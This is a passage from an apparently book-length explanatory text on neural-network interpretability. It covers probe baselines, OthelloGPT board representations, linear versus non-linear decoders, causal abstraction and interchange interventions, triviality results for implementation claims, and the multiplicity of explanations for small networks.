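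High selectivity rules out only one shortcut, memorizing words, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes a little far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still measures selectivity with the original design, but other targets come with other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale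 where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a more general baseline. The floor is the score that a decoder can reach from some simple description of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the score that the full input makes possible. The probe's result is then the share of the distance between them that it covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

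Some well-known results look weaker on this scale. Researchers had reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but Garg found that a classifier with access only to short word sequences from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. Probes for whether a statement is true did better. In one case Garg considered, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were tested on Spanish–English translations, where the wording of the training statements doesn't help. The probes reached 0.97, compared with a floor of 0.49.

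A falling score can also wrongly suggest that the network has failed. In a small network that Garg trained to combine the results of several studies, one probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on unfamiliar data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the target. The probe's share of the available range rose slightly, from 78 to 82 percent. The method also requires the observer to choose which description of the input sets the floor, and Garg recommends stating that choice before looking at any scores.

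### The Othello board

OthelloGPT is the best-known case in which such choices changed the answer. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, gave the network no hint of which squares are neighbors. After training on games of random legal play, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because another network trained without any games that begin on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

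They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained probes on the same trained network using different labels (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). A disc was "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer, in percent.

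| Decoder and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 20.4 | 25.0 |
| Non-linear; black, white, empty | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | Not tried | 0.4 |

On an untrained copy of the network, Li and colleagues' linear probes had an error rate of 26.7 percent at best, and their non-linear probes 25.4 percent. Training the network therefore lowered the error rate by about 6 percentage points for linear probes and nearly 24 for non-linear ones. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda and colleagues also report an untrained baseline, but its error rate is at least 63 percent. Guessing that every square is empty would give an error rate of only 53 percent, so their baseline is of little use for comparison.

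The two-bit example explains how the linear probe could fail with one set of labels and succeed with the other. A disc's color depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether it is white's turn. The disc is black when exactly one of these is true. If the activations encode both facts linearly, a linear probe can read off who owns the disc but cannot combine the two facts into a color. It can still identify empty squares, which make up about 47 percent of the board. A probe that identified all of those and guessed the color of every disc would be wrong on 26.5 percent of squares, close to the 25.0 percent that Nanda and colleagues measured. A non-linear probe recovers the color because it can combine the two facts.

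Changing the labels changed the result, but both results are correct, since one concerns color and the other ownership. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. In their example, a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between them. One could call this either a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's law. They conclude that "what constitutes a natural feature may be in the eye of the beholder".

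Some evidence suggests that ownership is more than a convenience for the decoder. Nanda and colleagues found that some of the network's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves, draw only on moves by the player about to move, and others only on the opponent's. Garg's floor, which is the accuracy of a decoder that knows who placed each disc but not which discs have flipped, also supports this reading. For color, the floor was 80 percent and the linear probe scored 74 percent, so who placed the discs could explain all of the probe's success. For ownership, the floor was 81 percent and the linear probe reached 99 percent, which means that the activations also reflect the flips.

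Interventions worked with both kinds of probe. Li and colleagues used the non-linear probe to change the color of one disc at a time, then counted missing and mistaken moves in the network's predictions for the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. Nanda and colleagues added the linear probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, and the average fell from 2.72 errors to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. They also found that in the second half of the game, the network often gets the legal moves right at a layer before the one where the whole board becomes readable. It may therefore have a second way to find moves that does not need the full board.

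*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network's linear code for the board is its only one. It trained a linear probe that reached 99.4 percent accuracy, removed from the activations the directions that probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe scored 33 percent, which is chance for three labels. The paper concludes that the network has a single representation of the board, but the experiment shows only that it has no second linear one. If the remaining activations still preserve the list of moves, a powerful enough decoder could reconstruct the board from them.

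Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for evidence that does not rely on probes, because probes can pick up accidental correlations and do not show how the squares relate to one another. They trained seven language models on Othello games and searched for a linear mapping to align one model's activations with another's. The aligned activations matched closely, with up to 99 percent accuracy even when the procedure had no paired examples to learn from. Yuan and Søgaard take this as stronger evidence that the models learn the board. The result shows that different networks arrive at similar activations, but the similarity could come partly from patterns in the moves, since all the models trained on the same games.

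### For and against linear decoders

Most of this work favors linear decoders. The best reason is that neurons also start from a weighted sum, so a neuron in the next layer can read any property that a linear decoder can, and in the same way. A property in non-linear form needs further processing before a neuron can respond to it directly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks develop linear codes. Linear decoders also make it easier to trace where a property comes from. In networks like OthelloGPT, the activations at each layer are the sum of what earlier components have contributed, so a linear function of them splits exactly into one part for each contribution.

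Linear decoders are also often sufficient. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama model on sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes recovered the spatial relation almost perfectly, and non-linear ones did no better. They also tested whether the direction for "above and right" is the sum of the directions for "above" and "right". In the full activations, the average angle between the combined direction and the sum was 67 degrees, a poor match. After they reduced the activations to a few dimensions chosen to capture the spatial relations, it was 6 degrees. They take the smaller angle as evidence of an orderly internal space. However, vectors line up by chance far more easily in a few dimensions than in thousands, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

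One objection to linear decoders is that they are more powerful than they sound. If a network has 4,096 activations per input and a researcher has 4,000 examples, some linear decoder will almost certainly fit any labels, even random ones. Testing on new examples exposes this overfitting, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still got 71.2 percent of the random tags right on text it had not trained on, because the same words came up again. In their 2025 work on world models, Li and colleagues add that the input may already contain a target in linear form, so they count a world model as learned only if a comparable decoder fails on the input.

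Linear decoders can miss information. In OthelloGPT, for example, they missed the color of the discs, which non-linear probes recovered. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that activations can hold a great deal of information about a target but very little that a restricted decoder can use. When a non-linear probe beats a linear one, though, it isn't obvious whether the network has a non-linear code or the larger probe has learned to compute the property itself. Control tasks and untrained networks help to decide between the two. In the Othello case, the non-linear probe did badly on an untrained network, so the probe's size alone didn't explain its success on the trained one.

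A linear decoder can read some codes only by using several directions at once. Suppose a network uses two activations to place the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. No single direction gives the number of the day, but a linear decoder with seven outputs can identify it by checking which day's direction the activations lie furthest along. A researcher who looked for only one direction would therefore report a failure, even though a decoder with seven would be perfectly accurate.

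Word order needs a richer code. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, consider a network that represents a sentence by adding up one vector per word. It would represent "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" identically, because the order of addition makes no difference. They propose that networks combine each word's vector $f_i$ with a vector $r_i$ for its role, such as subject or object:

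$$h = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the tensor product, a grid of each number in $f_i$ multiplied by each number in $r_i$. If the role vectors for subject and object are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the sum has the subject's vector in its first column and the object's in its second, so exchanging the two words changes the result. $W$ and $b$ turn the grid into a list of activations. McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to several networks, replaced the real activations with its output and found that the networks' behavior hardly changed. They could also edit the activations to move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in a sentence about both, and the network then behaved as if its input had been the edited sentence. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) applies the same idea to OthelloGPT by combining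 squares with disc colors, a structure that separate probes for each of the 64 squares don't use.

Linear decoders still work on such a code, since a linear function can recover the word in each role, so these results count only against the narrower assumption that every property has its own single direction. Whether linear decoders are the right class depends on how the rest of the network uses the activations, which decoding alone cannot establish. The same question about which functions to allow comes up again for the mappings used in causal abstraction.

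### Naming what a decoder finds

Even with a perfect decoder, we still have to decide what to call the property it finds. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses a network trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars. Researchers reported that it had learned the concept of an airplane, because one of its neurons responded most strongly to the parts of images that show airplanes. They chose the name by comparing those parts with a fixed list of labeled objects, so they could not have found a concept missing from the list. Asking people to look at the image parts removes that limit, but people supply their own interpretation. Räz notes that the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane.

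Probes have the same weakness, because they learn a concept only from labeled examples. If every airplane in the examples is also a shiny tube, and every shiny tube an airplane, the labels for the two concepts are identical and produce the same probe. New examples that have only one of the two properties can show which one the probe detects. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, used artificial images that varied in shape, layout and style of outline. In one experiment, all the images that taught a probe the concept "horizontal" also had the same shape and outline. They then tested the probe on other combinations, where it would fail if it had learned the wrong property. Lovering and Pavlick count a system as having a concept if a linear probe can learn to detect it. They acknowledge that the same activations could pass with one kind of probe and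 fail with another.

The Othello labels are open to the same doubt. Nanda and colleagues labeled black discs "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white discs "mine" on even-numbered ones. As long as the players alternate, this gives the same labels as calling the discs of whoever is about to move "mine". But a player with no legal move has to pass, and the opponent then moves twice in a row. After that, the two methods label every disc differently. Probe accuracy on positions that follow a pass would help to show whether "mine" correctly describes what the network tracks.

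## Whether the network uses what can be read off

A network may not use a property that a probe reads from it perfectly, even if the researcher has named the property correctly. One example involves a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees, who see two pairs of objects and judge whether the pairs are alike. The pairs are alike if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Two stars are therefore like two circles, and a star with a circle is like a square with a cross, but two stars are not like a square with a cross.

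Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that can do this when the numbers 0 and 1 stand for the objects. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for the function that turns negative numbers into zero, it computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4),\quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

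$$k_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),\quad k_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2),\quad k_3 = h_1 + h_2,\quad k_4 = h_3 + h_4$$

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(k_1 + k_2 - 0.99\,k_3 - 0.99\,k_4)$$

An output of zero means that the pairs are alike, and a positive output means that they are not.

| Input | $h$ | $k$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | Not alike |
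| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | Alike |

For the second input, the sum in the last line is −1.98, which the final ReLU turns into 0. With plus signs instead of minus signs, the sum would be 1.98 and the answer would be wrong.

A linear probe trained on $h$ can identify perfectly which object in a mismatched first pair is the 1, because $h_1$ is 1 only when the first object is the 1, and $h_2$ is 1 only when the second is. But the next layer uses only the sum $h_1 + h_2$, so changing the two activations from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while the network is running leaves every later number the same. The network therefore does not use the order of the objects, even though the probe can read it from $h$.

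Trained networks probably hold a lot of information they don't use, since their activations preserve much of the input and training scores only the output. Interventions can show which activations affect the output, as they did for OthelloGPT's representation of the board. But to claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, one also has to say what effect each intervention should have.

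### Algorithms and networks as causal models

Geiger and colleagues describe the algorithm and the network in the same terms, as causal models. A causal model has a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. If there are no loops, one can run the model by starting from the inputs and working forward. The obvious algorithm for the task is a circuit with four inputs and three further variables:

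$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2],\qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4],\qquad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

A bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches, so $C$ is 0. On (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, so $C$ is 1.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If someone runs the circuit on (1, 0, 1, 1) but holds $B_2$ at 0, $C$ becomes 1 and stays 1 even if the last two inputs change. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that takes its constant from a run on another input. Here, the 0 could come from the run on (1, 0, 1, 0).

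A researcher can run the same experiment on the network by giving it the input (1, 0, 1, 1) and replacing $h_3$ and $h_4$ with their values on the input (1, 0, 1, 0), which are 1 and 0. The activations $h$ are now (1, 0, 1, 0), so the output is 0, meaning "alike", as the circuit predicts.

If the predictions hold for every such intervention, the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network. More exactly, each variable $X$ of the algorithm gets its own group of the network's variables and a function $\pi_X$ that translates the group's values into values of $X$. The groups may not overlap, and some of the network's variables may belong to none. In the example, $B_1$ gets $h_1$ and $h_2$, $B_2$ gets $h_3$ and $h_4$, and $C$ gets $y$. The function for $B_1$ gives 1 when $h_1 = h_2$, and the function for $C$ gives 1 when $y \le 0$. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the $k$ layer. The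 requirement is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the network under an intervention $i$ on one or more groups, $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm $H$, and $\tau$ applies all the functions $\pi_X$ together. Running the altered network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the altered algorithm.

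Even here, the verdict depends on which interventions count. No input makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equal to 1, because $x_1$ cannot be both larger and smaller than $x_2$. Suppose a researcher forces them to 1 anyway while the second pair matches. The two activations are equal, so the function for $B_1$ returns a match, and the circuit predicts "alike". But the network's output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "not alike". This failure doesn't count under the definition, because constructive abstraction covers only values that arise from running the network on its inputs. Someone who wanted the circuit to predict the effects of arbitrary changes would reach a different verdict.

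### Implementation relative to a class of mappings

Someone chose this network's weights by hand so that separate groups of neurons would make the comparisons. Training rarely produces such a clear separation. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers who trained a network on a version of the task with objects coded as lists of numbers could not find groups of neurons that played the parts of $B_1$ and $B_2$. They found counterparts to $B_1$ and $B_2$ once they rotated the space of activations within a layer, which replaces the neurons' values with weighted sums of those values.

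The definition therefore allows a translation before the grouping. A translation is a one-to-one recoding of the network's variables, so it loses no information. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the class of allowed translations, such as all rotations or all invertible functions. The network $L$ implements the algorithm $H$, relative to $\mathcal{C}$, if some translation in $\mathcal{C}$ turns $L$ into a model of which $H$ is a constructive abstraction. Geiger and colleagues call this relation abstraction-under-translation. It holds between two causal models, so anyone who says that a brain or a computer chip implements an algorithm must first describe it as a causal model.

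In practice, researchers usually search for a suitable rotation by gradient descent, a method called distributed alignment search. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write the interchange intervention it uses as

$$r' = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\, r_{\text{source}}$$

The rows of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the carrier, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term takes everything outside the carrier from the run on one input, the base. The second takes the carrier's content from the run on another input, the source. Training adjusts $Q$ to make the network's output after these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which they match.

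The answer now depends on $\mathcal{C}$, as another example from Geiger and colleagues shows. Suppose a system computes $D_1 = [A_1 = A_2]$, computes the final answer $D_2$ in a single step from all four inputs, and copies $D_2$ to its output. Nothing in the system uses $D_1$. One can recode the pair $(D_1, D_2)$ as $(D_1, [D_1 = D_2])$ without losing information, and $[D_1 = D_2]$ always equals $B_2$. In the recoded variables, the system is exactly the circuit, even though most people would say that it does not solve the task by comparing two comparisons.

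Setting $B_1$ to 1 in this system requires holding $D_1$ at 1 and also giving $D_2$ a new mechanism that compares only the last two inputs, which is closer to rebuilding part of the system than to changing a value in it. Still, if $\mathcal{C}$ contains every one-to-one recoding, the system implements the circuit, and a variable that was unused in one description is used in the other.

### Triviality arguments, old and new

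Philosophers met this difficulty long before anyone applied it to trained networks. On early accounts, a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the steps match. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes it trivial to claim that a system carries out a computation. Suppose a machine passes through the states A, B, A, B, and over the same period a rock passes through four physical states as it warms in the sun. If we label the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", every step of the machine matches a step of the rock.

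David Chalmers replied in 1996 with stricter conditions. The computation's state must have several components, each realized in its own part of the physical system, and the causal relations between those parts must mirror the computation's rules. The labels on the rock fail this test because they don't specify what the rock would have done from a state it never entered, and because no part of the rock corresponds to a part of the machine's state. Abstraction-under-translation makes the same idea precise, so it ought to rule out the rock too.

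It is not safe from a stronger version of the argument. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translations can be any one-to-one functions within each layer, then any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts and all digital images of a given size are.
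- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output is the clear winner for at least some setting of the activations.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
- The network already solves the task.

Because of the last assumption, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network. Under the theorem, the network counts as implementing all of these algorithms, however differently they reach those answers. But people who ask what algorithm a network has internalized want to know how it reaches its answers.

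The second assumption also excludes some networks, including the small one above. There, a first pair of (0, 0) and a first pair of (1, 1) produce the same activations, so no recoding of the hidden layers can recover the first object, and an algorithm that carries that object forward cannot be aligned with those layers. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, satisfy the assumption with probability 1 before training if their numbers have unlimited precision.

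The proof works by hiding a table of answers in the translation. Suppose the network loses no information, and the translation has one coordinate for $B_2$ and one spare. The translation gives each activation pattern that occurs in an ordinary run a unique label and writes it in both coordinates. The input (1, 0, 1, 1) might become (17, 17) and the input (1, 0, 1, 0) might become (42, 42). Either coordinate then identifies the input, so anyone with the right table can use it to look up the value of $B_2$ or any other variable.

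An interchange intervention now produces a combination such as (42, 17), which never occurs in an ordinary run. The 42 means that the second pair differs, and the 17 means that the rest of the input is that of (1, 0, 1, 1), where the first pair also differs, so the circuit's answer is "alike". The translation has to send (42, 17) back to some activation pattern. Because no ordinary run uses this combination, the person constructing the translation may choose any unused pattern that makes the rest of the network answer "alike". There are always enough unused patterns, because the inputs and interventions require only countably many, while uncountably many produce each answer. This is because small changes to a pattern that clearly produces an answer do not alter that answer. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

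Here the translation computes what the algorithm would do and selects activations to match, so the network contributes very little beyond its ability to produce each answer.

### What happens when the mappings are learned

A mapping that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They began with networks with three layers of 16 neurons that solved the pairs task with over 99 percent accuracy. For the non-linear mappings they used reversible networks, which are small neural networks whose inputs can be computed from their outputs.

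With linear mappings, the two-comparison circuit fitted the earlier layers well and the third layer much worse, which would suggest that the network makes its comparisons early. With non-linear mappings, intervention accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers, so the difference between layers disappeared. Non-linear mappings also reached more than 80 percent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

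The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested four models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Each model read short texts that introduced two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and broke off just as one was giving something to the other. The model had to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the giver was the person named first or second. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear mappings aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained versions of all four. The largest model began to get the answers right after about 3,000 steps of training, yet a sufficiently complex mapping aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly at every stage, including before the first step.

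The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, which an untrained network does not, so it does not cover these cases. It needs this assumption because, under a one-to-one mapping, a swap that puts back the values already there leaves the network's activations unchanged, and an untrained network still gives its usual wrong answer. The tests, however, swapped in values from other inputs, and for those swaps the mapping can set the activations to whatever produces the right answer.

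Some mappings were hard to learn. One algorithm for the pairs task copies the first object forward and compares it with the others at the end, and intervention accuracy for this algorithm stayed around 50 percent with every kind of mapping. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, a non-linear mapping exceeded 99 percent on those 1,000, so it could memorize the required lookup table only when the table was small. Geiger and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the mappings are strikingly difficult to find, but in the pairs task this was true for one of the three algorithms.

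The exception may reveal something about the network. In its third layer, the closest pairs of inputs with the same results for both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest pairs with different results were about 0.015 apart. The network still distinguished the individual objects, but by differences about 45 times smaller than the ones that mattered for its answer. A mapping that recovers the first object exists in principle, but it has to magnify those differences.

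### Allowing only linear mappings

The simplest way to keep the theorem from applying is to restrict $\mathcal{C}$ to linear mappings, as most researchers already do. The best evidence for this restriction comes from networks whose algorithm is known in advance. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three comparisons, $p$, $q$ and $r$, in which the correct answer is $(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r)$, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". This is equivalent to $q \wedge (p \vee r)$ by the distributive law, so two algorithms can give the same answer on every input while using different intermediate steps. They trained one network so that its second layer had to hold the first algorithm's intermediate steps, and another so that its second layer had to hold the second algorithm's.

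At that layer, linear mappings fitted each network's own algorithm almost perfectly, but their intervention accuracy for the rival algorithm was only about 0.75 in the first network and about 0.65 in the second. With non-linear mappings, both algorithms fitted both networks, so the tests no longer distinguished the algorithm each network had learned in training from its rival.

Linear mappings also followed the largest Pythia model's progress fairly closely, fitting the algorithm well only after the model had learned the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear mapping can also do part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results more, but say they cannot justify this with a formal argument.

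Linear interventions can also mislead in a way that has nothing to do with the mapping's complexity. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that swapping the contents of a carrier may work by waking up a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose that an activation $a$ is 1 or −1 depending on the target, but nothing reads it, while an activation $b$ strongly affects the output but is 0 on every input. A researcher takes the diagonal direction between them as the carrier. Its value correlates perfectly with the target, because of $a$. In a swap from the source (−1, 0) into the base (1, 0), the formula for interchange interventions gives

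$$r' = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = (0, -1)$$

The swap has moved $b$ to −1 and changed the output. The carrier passes the probe test because of $a$ and the intervention test because of $b$, but the network never connects the two in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues replied that people can still use such a carrier to predict and control the network, which may be all they want from it. But this control is not evidence that the network itself uses the target.

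The restriction can also exclude too much. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. A linear mapping cannot separate the positions, so a definition limited to linear mappings would exclude a carrier that these networks plainly depend on. Geiger and colleagues knew of no similar case in a large pretrained language model, where linear mappings have worked well. That is a good reason to try linear mappings first, but a finding about one kind of network cannot be part of what "implements" means.

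### Prediction and explanation

Another response is to allow any class of mappings but require a mapping to keep working on new inputs. The construction in the proof would fail this test because its table has entries only for the inputs it was built from. Some of the learned mappings fail too. When Sutter and colleagues tested the largest Pythia model with names that had not appeared in the mapping's training data, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained model, a failure that ordinary held-out sentences had not revealed. On the trained model, the non-linear mapping remained perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

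Huang and colleagues also used carriers to predict when a model would make mistakes. They worked mainly with Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, and used linear mappings to find the carriers on familiar inputs. They then created new inputs by changing features that should not matter, such as the currency symbol in a question about prices. For each new input, they inserted the carrier's content into runs on inputs that the model had answered correctly. If the output changed as the algorithm required, they predicted that the model would answer the new input correctly.

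This method gave the best predictions in 8 of 10 tests. On the task with two names, a probe trained to predict the model's mistakes from activations outside the carrier scored 0.737 on familiar inputs, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Its score fell to 0.541 when the names came from another language, but held up when the sentences were rephrased. A probe on the last token of the prompt fell from 0.822 to 0.607 with the new names and to 0.444 with rephrased sentences. The method based on the carrier scored 0.999 on familiar inputs and 0.997 with the new names. Idle information, which the model does not use, can correlate with the model's success on familiar inputs, but the correlation may not last when the inputs change.

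Some carriers in early layers passed nearly every swap but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes their content correctly even when its final answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest using prediction to choose between carriers that do equally well on swaps. They used only linear mappings, so their results do not show whether a more powerful mapping would predict as well.

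Requiring a mapping to make correct predictions on new inputs does not remove the observer's judgment either, because someone has to decide which inputs are a fair test. A mapping for the names task may work for new names but fail on sentences with three people. Outputs on new inputs also cannot distinguish two algorithms that always agree, like the pair from the distributive law, and only the success or failure of their mappings could distinguish them.

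Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence. They keep the bare definition, which allows any class of translations, but deny that every true claim of implementation explains something. They argue that if a person wants to control one network on one fixed set of inputs, it is hard to see what more they could ask for, since the mapping specifies exactly which intervention will have which effect. But people usually observe a small sample of behavior and want to know what the system will do in other situations or after further training, and they often have only a vague idea of what the task includes.

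Their example is a child who has solved the pairs task with shapes and faces. Someone who thinks the child has internalized the two-comparison circuit should expect the child to solve it with arrows pointing up and down too, because the child only has to apply the same comparison to the new objects. If the child fails, the hypothesis was wrong, or at least too broad. A gerrymandered mapping matches each state the child has been in with a state of the circuit, but it gives no reason to expect the match to hold when the objects are arrows.

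This position is consistent, but it makes "implements" very uninformative. A network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task, so we learn nothing about how it works from the fact that it implements a particular one. The informative claim is that the algorithm explains the network's behavior, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that good explanations depend on the goals, interests and background knowledge of the people who want them.

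### Neurons as natural parts

If the trouble comes from recoding, one could forbid it and use only the parts the network already has. The reason for treating neurons as those parts lies in the network's calculation rather than in human convenience. The network applies functions such as ReLU to each neuron separately, which singles out neurons from all other directions in the space of activations. For example, if a layer's sums are (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the space by 45 degrees first changes the sums to $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotated directions describe the same activations equally well, but the network does not apply ReLU to them separately.

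Some of the evidence is against neurons, however. In the network trained on the pairs task, no neurons matched the two comparisons until researchers rotated the activations, and Sutter and colleagues generally got their worst results when they allowed no recoding. Many researchers also believe that a typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated concepts.

If that belief were wrong and most neurons had one main job each, neurons would be better candidates for natural parts. An algorithm's variables still might not correspond to separate groups of neurons, because a variable such as "the second pair matches" could depend on hundreds of neurons, some of which also served other variables. Someone would also have to describe each neuron's main job and decide how many exceptions to tolerate, and the same choices arise in naming what a probe finds.

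### Several explanations of one network

Even if only neurons counted as parts, a network could still have more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that had learned XOR, a function of two bits that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. They used only groups of neurons, without rotations, and cutoffs that turned activations into 0 or 1.

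Starting from algorithms, they tested only two ways of building XOR from simpler logical operations and found 159 mappings with perfect intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Starting from the network, they looked for subnetworks that computed XOR when everything else was removed, and found 85. Each subnetwork allowed an average of about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logical operations, for a total of more than 45,000.

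A neuron can have more than one reading. For example, a neuron that adds two bits outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. With a cutoff between 0 and 1 it computes "or", and with a cutoff between 1 and 2 it computes "and". The rest of the network may rule out one of these readings, but a small network with only four basic inputs has little else that could do so.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when they started from subnetworks. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working subnetworks. Nobody can make such a count for a large language model, so the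 problem may shrink at that scale, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that someone would have to show why.

Preferring the simplest explanation did not identify a single one in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject an entirely different account of a network because it involved one more neuron. A stricter definition might require an explanation to account for every part of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. One could also stop expecting a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, start from different quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever suits the problem.

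Once the algorithm, the admissible class and the inputs are fixed, whether a suitable mapping exists is a fact about the network. Suitable mappings can exist for two different algorithms without contradiction, so "the network has internalized this algorithm" can be true of both in the sense of the definition. "This is the algorithm that the network has internalized" means that no other algorithm qualifies, which was almost never true in these experiments.

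Giving the network more tasks did reduce the number of rival explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. They had expected a network with more tasks to use its activations more efficiently, leaving fewer neurons free to play a part in alternative explanations of the same behavior.

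## Defining a world model

A network that has to handle many tasks in one environment could use a single model of that environment for all of them. Researchers often say that capable networks have internalized such a world model, but they mean different things by the term. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

### Prediction, behavior and internal states

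In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, a world model predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define it as a probability distribution, which in simplified notation is

$$P_\theta(s', o', r \mid s, a)$$

A model with weights $\theta$ takes the current state $s$ and an action $a$, and assigns probabilities to the next state $s'$, the next observation $o'$ and the reward $r$. Engineers usually build such a model as a separate component, so they know where it is and what they trained it to do.

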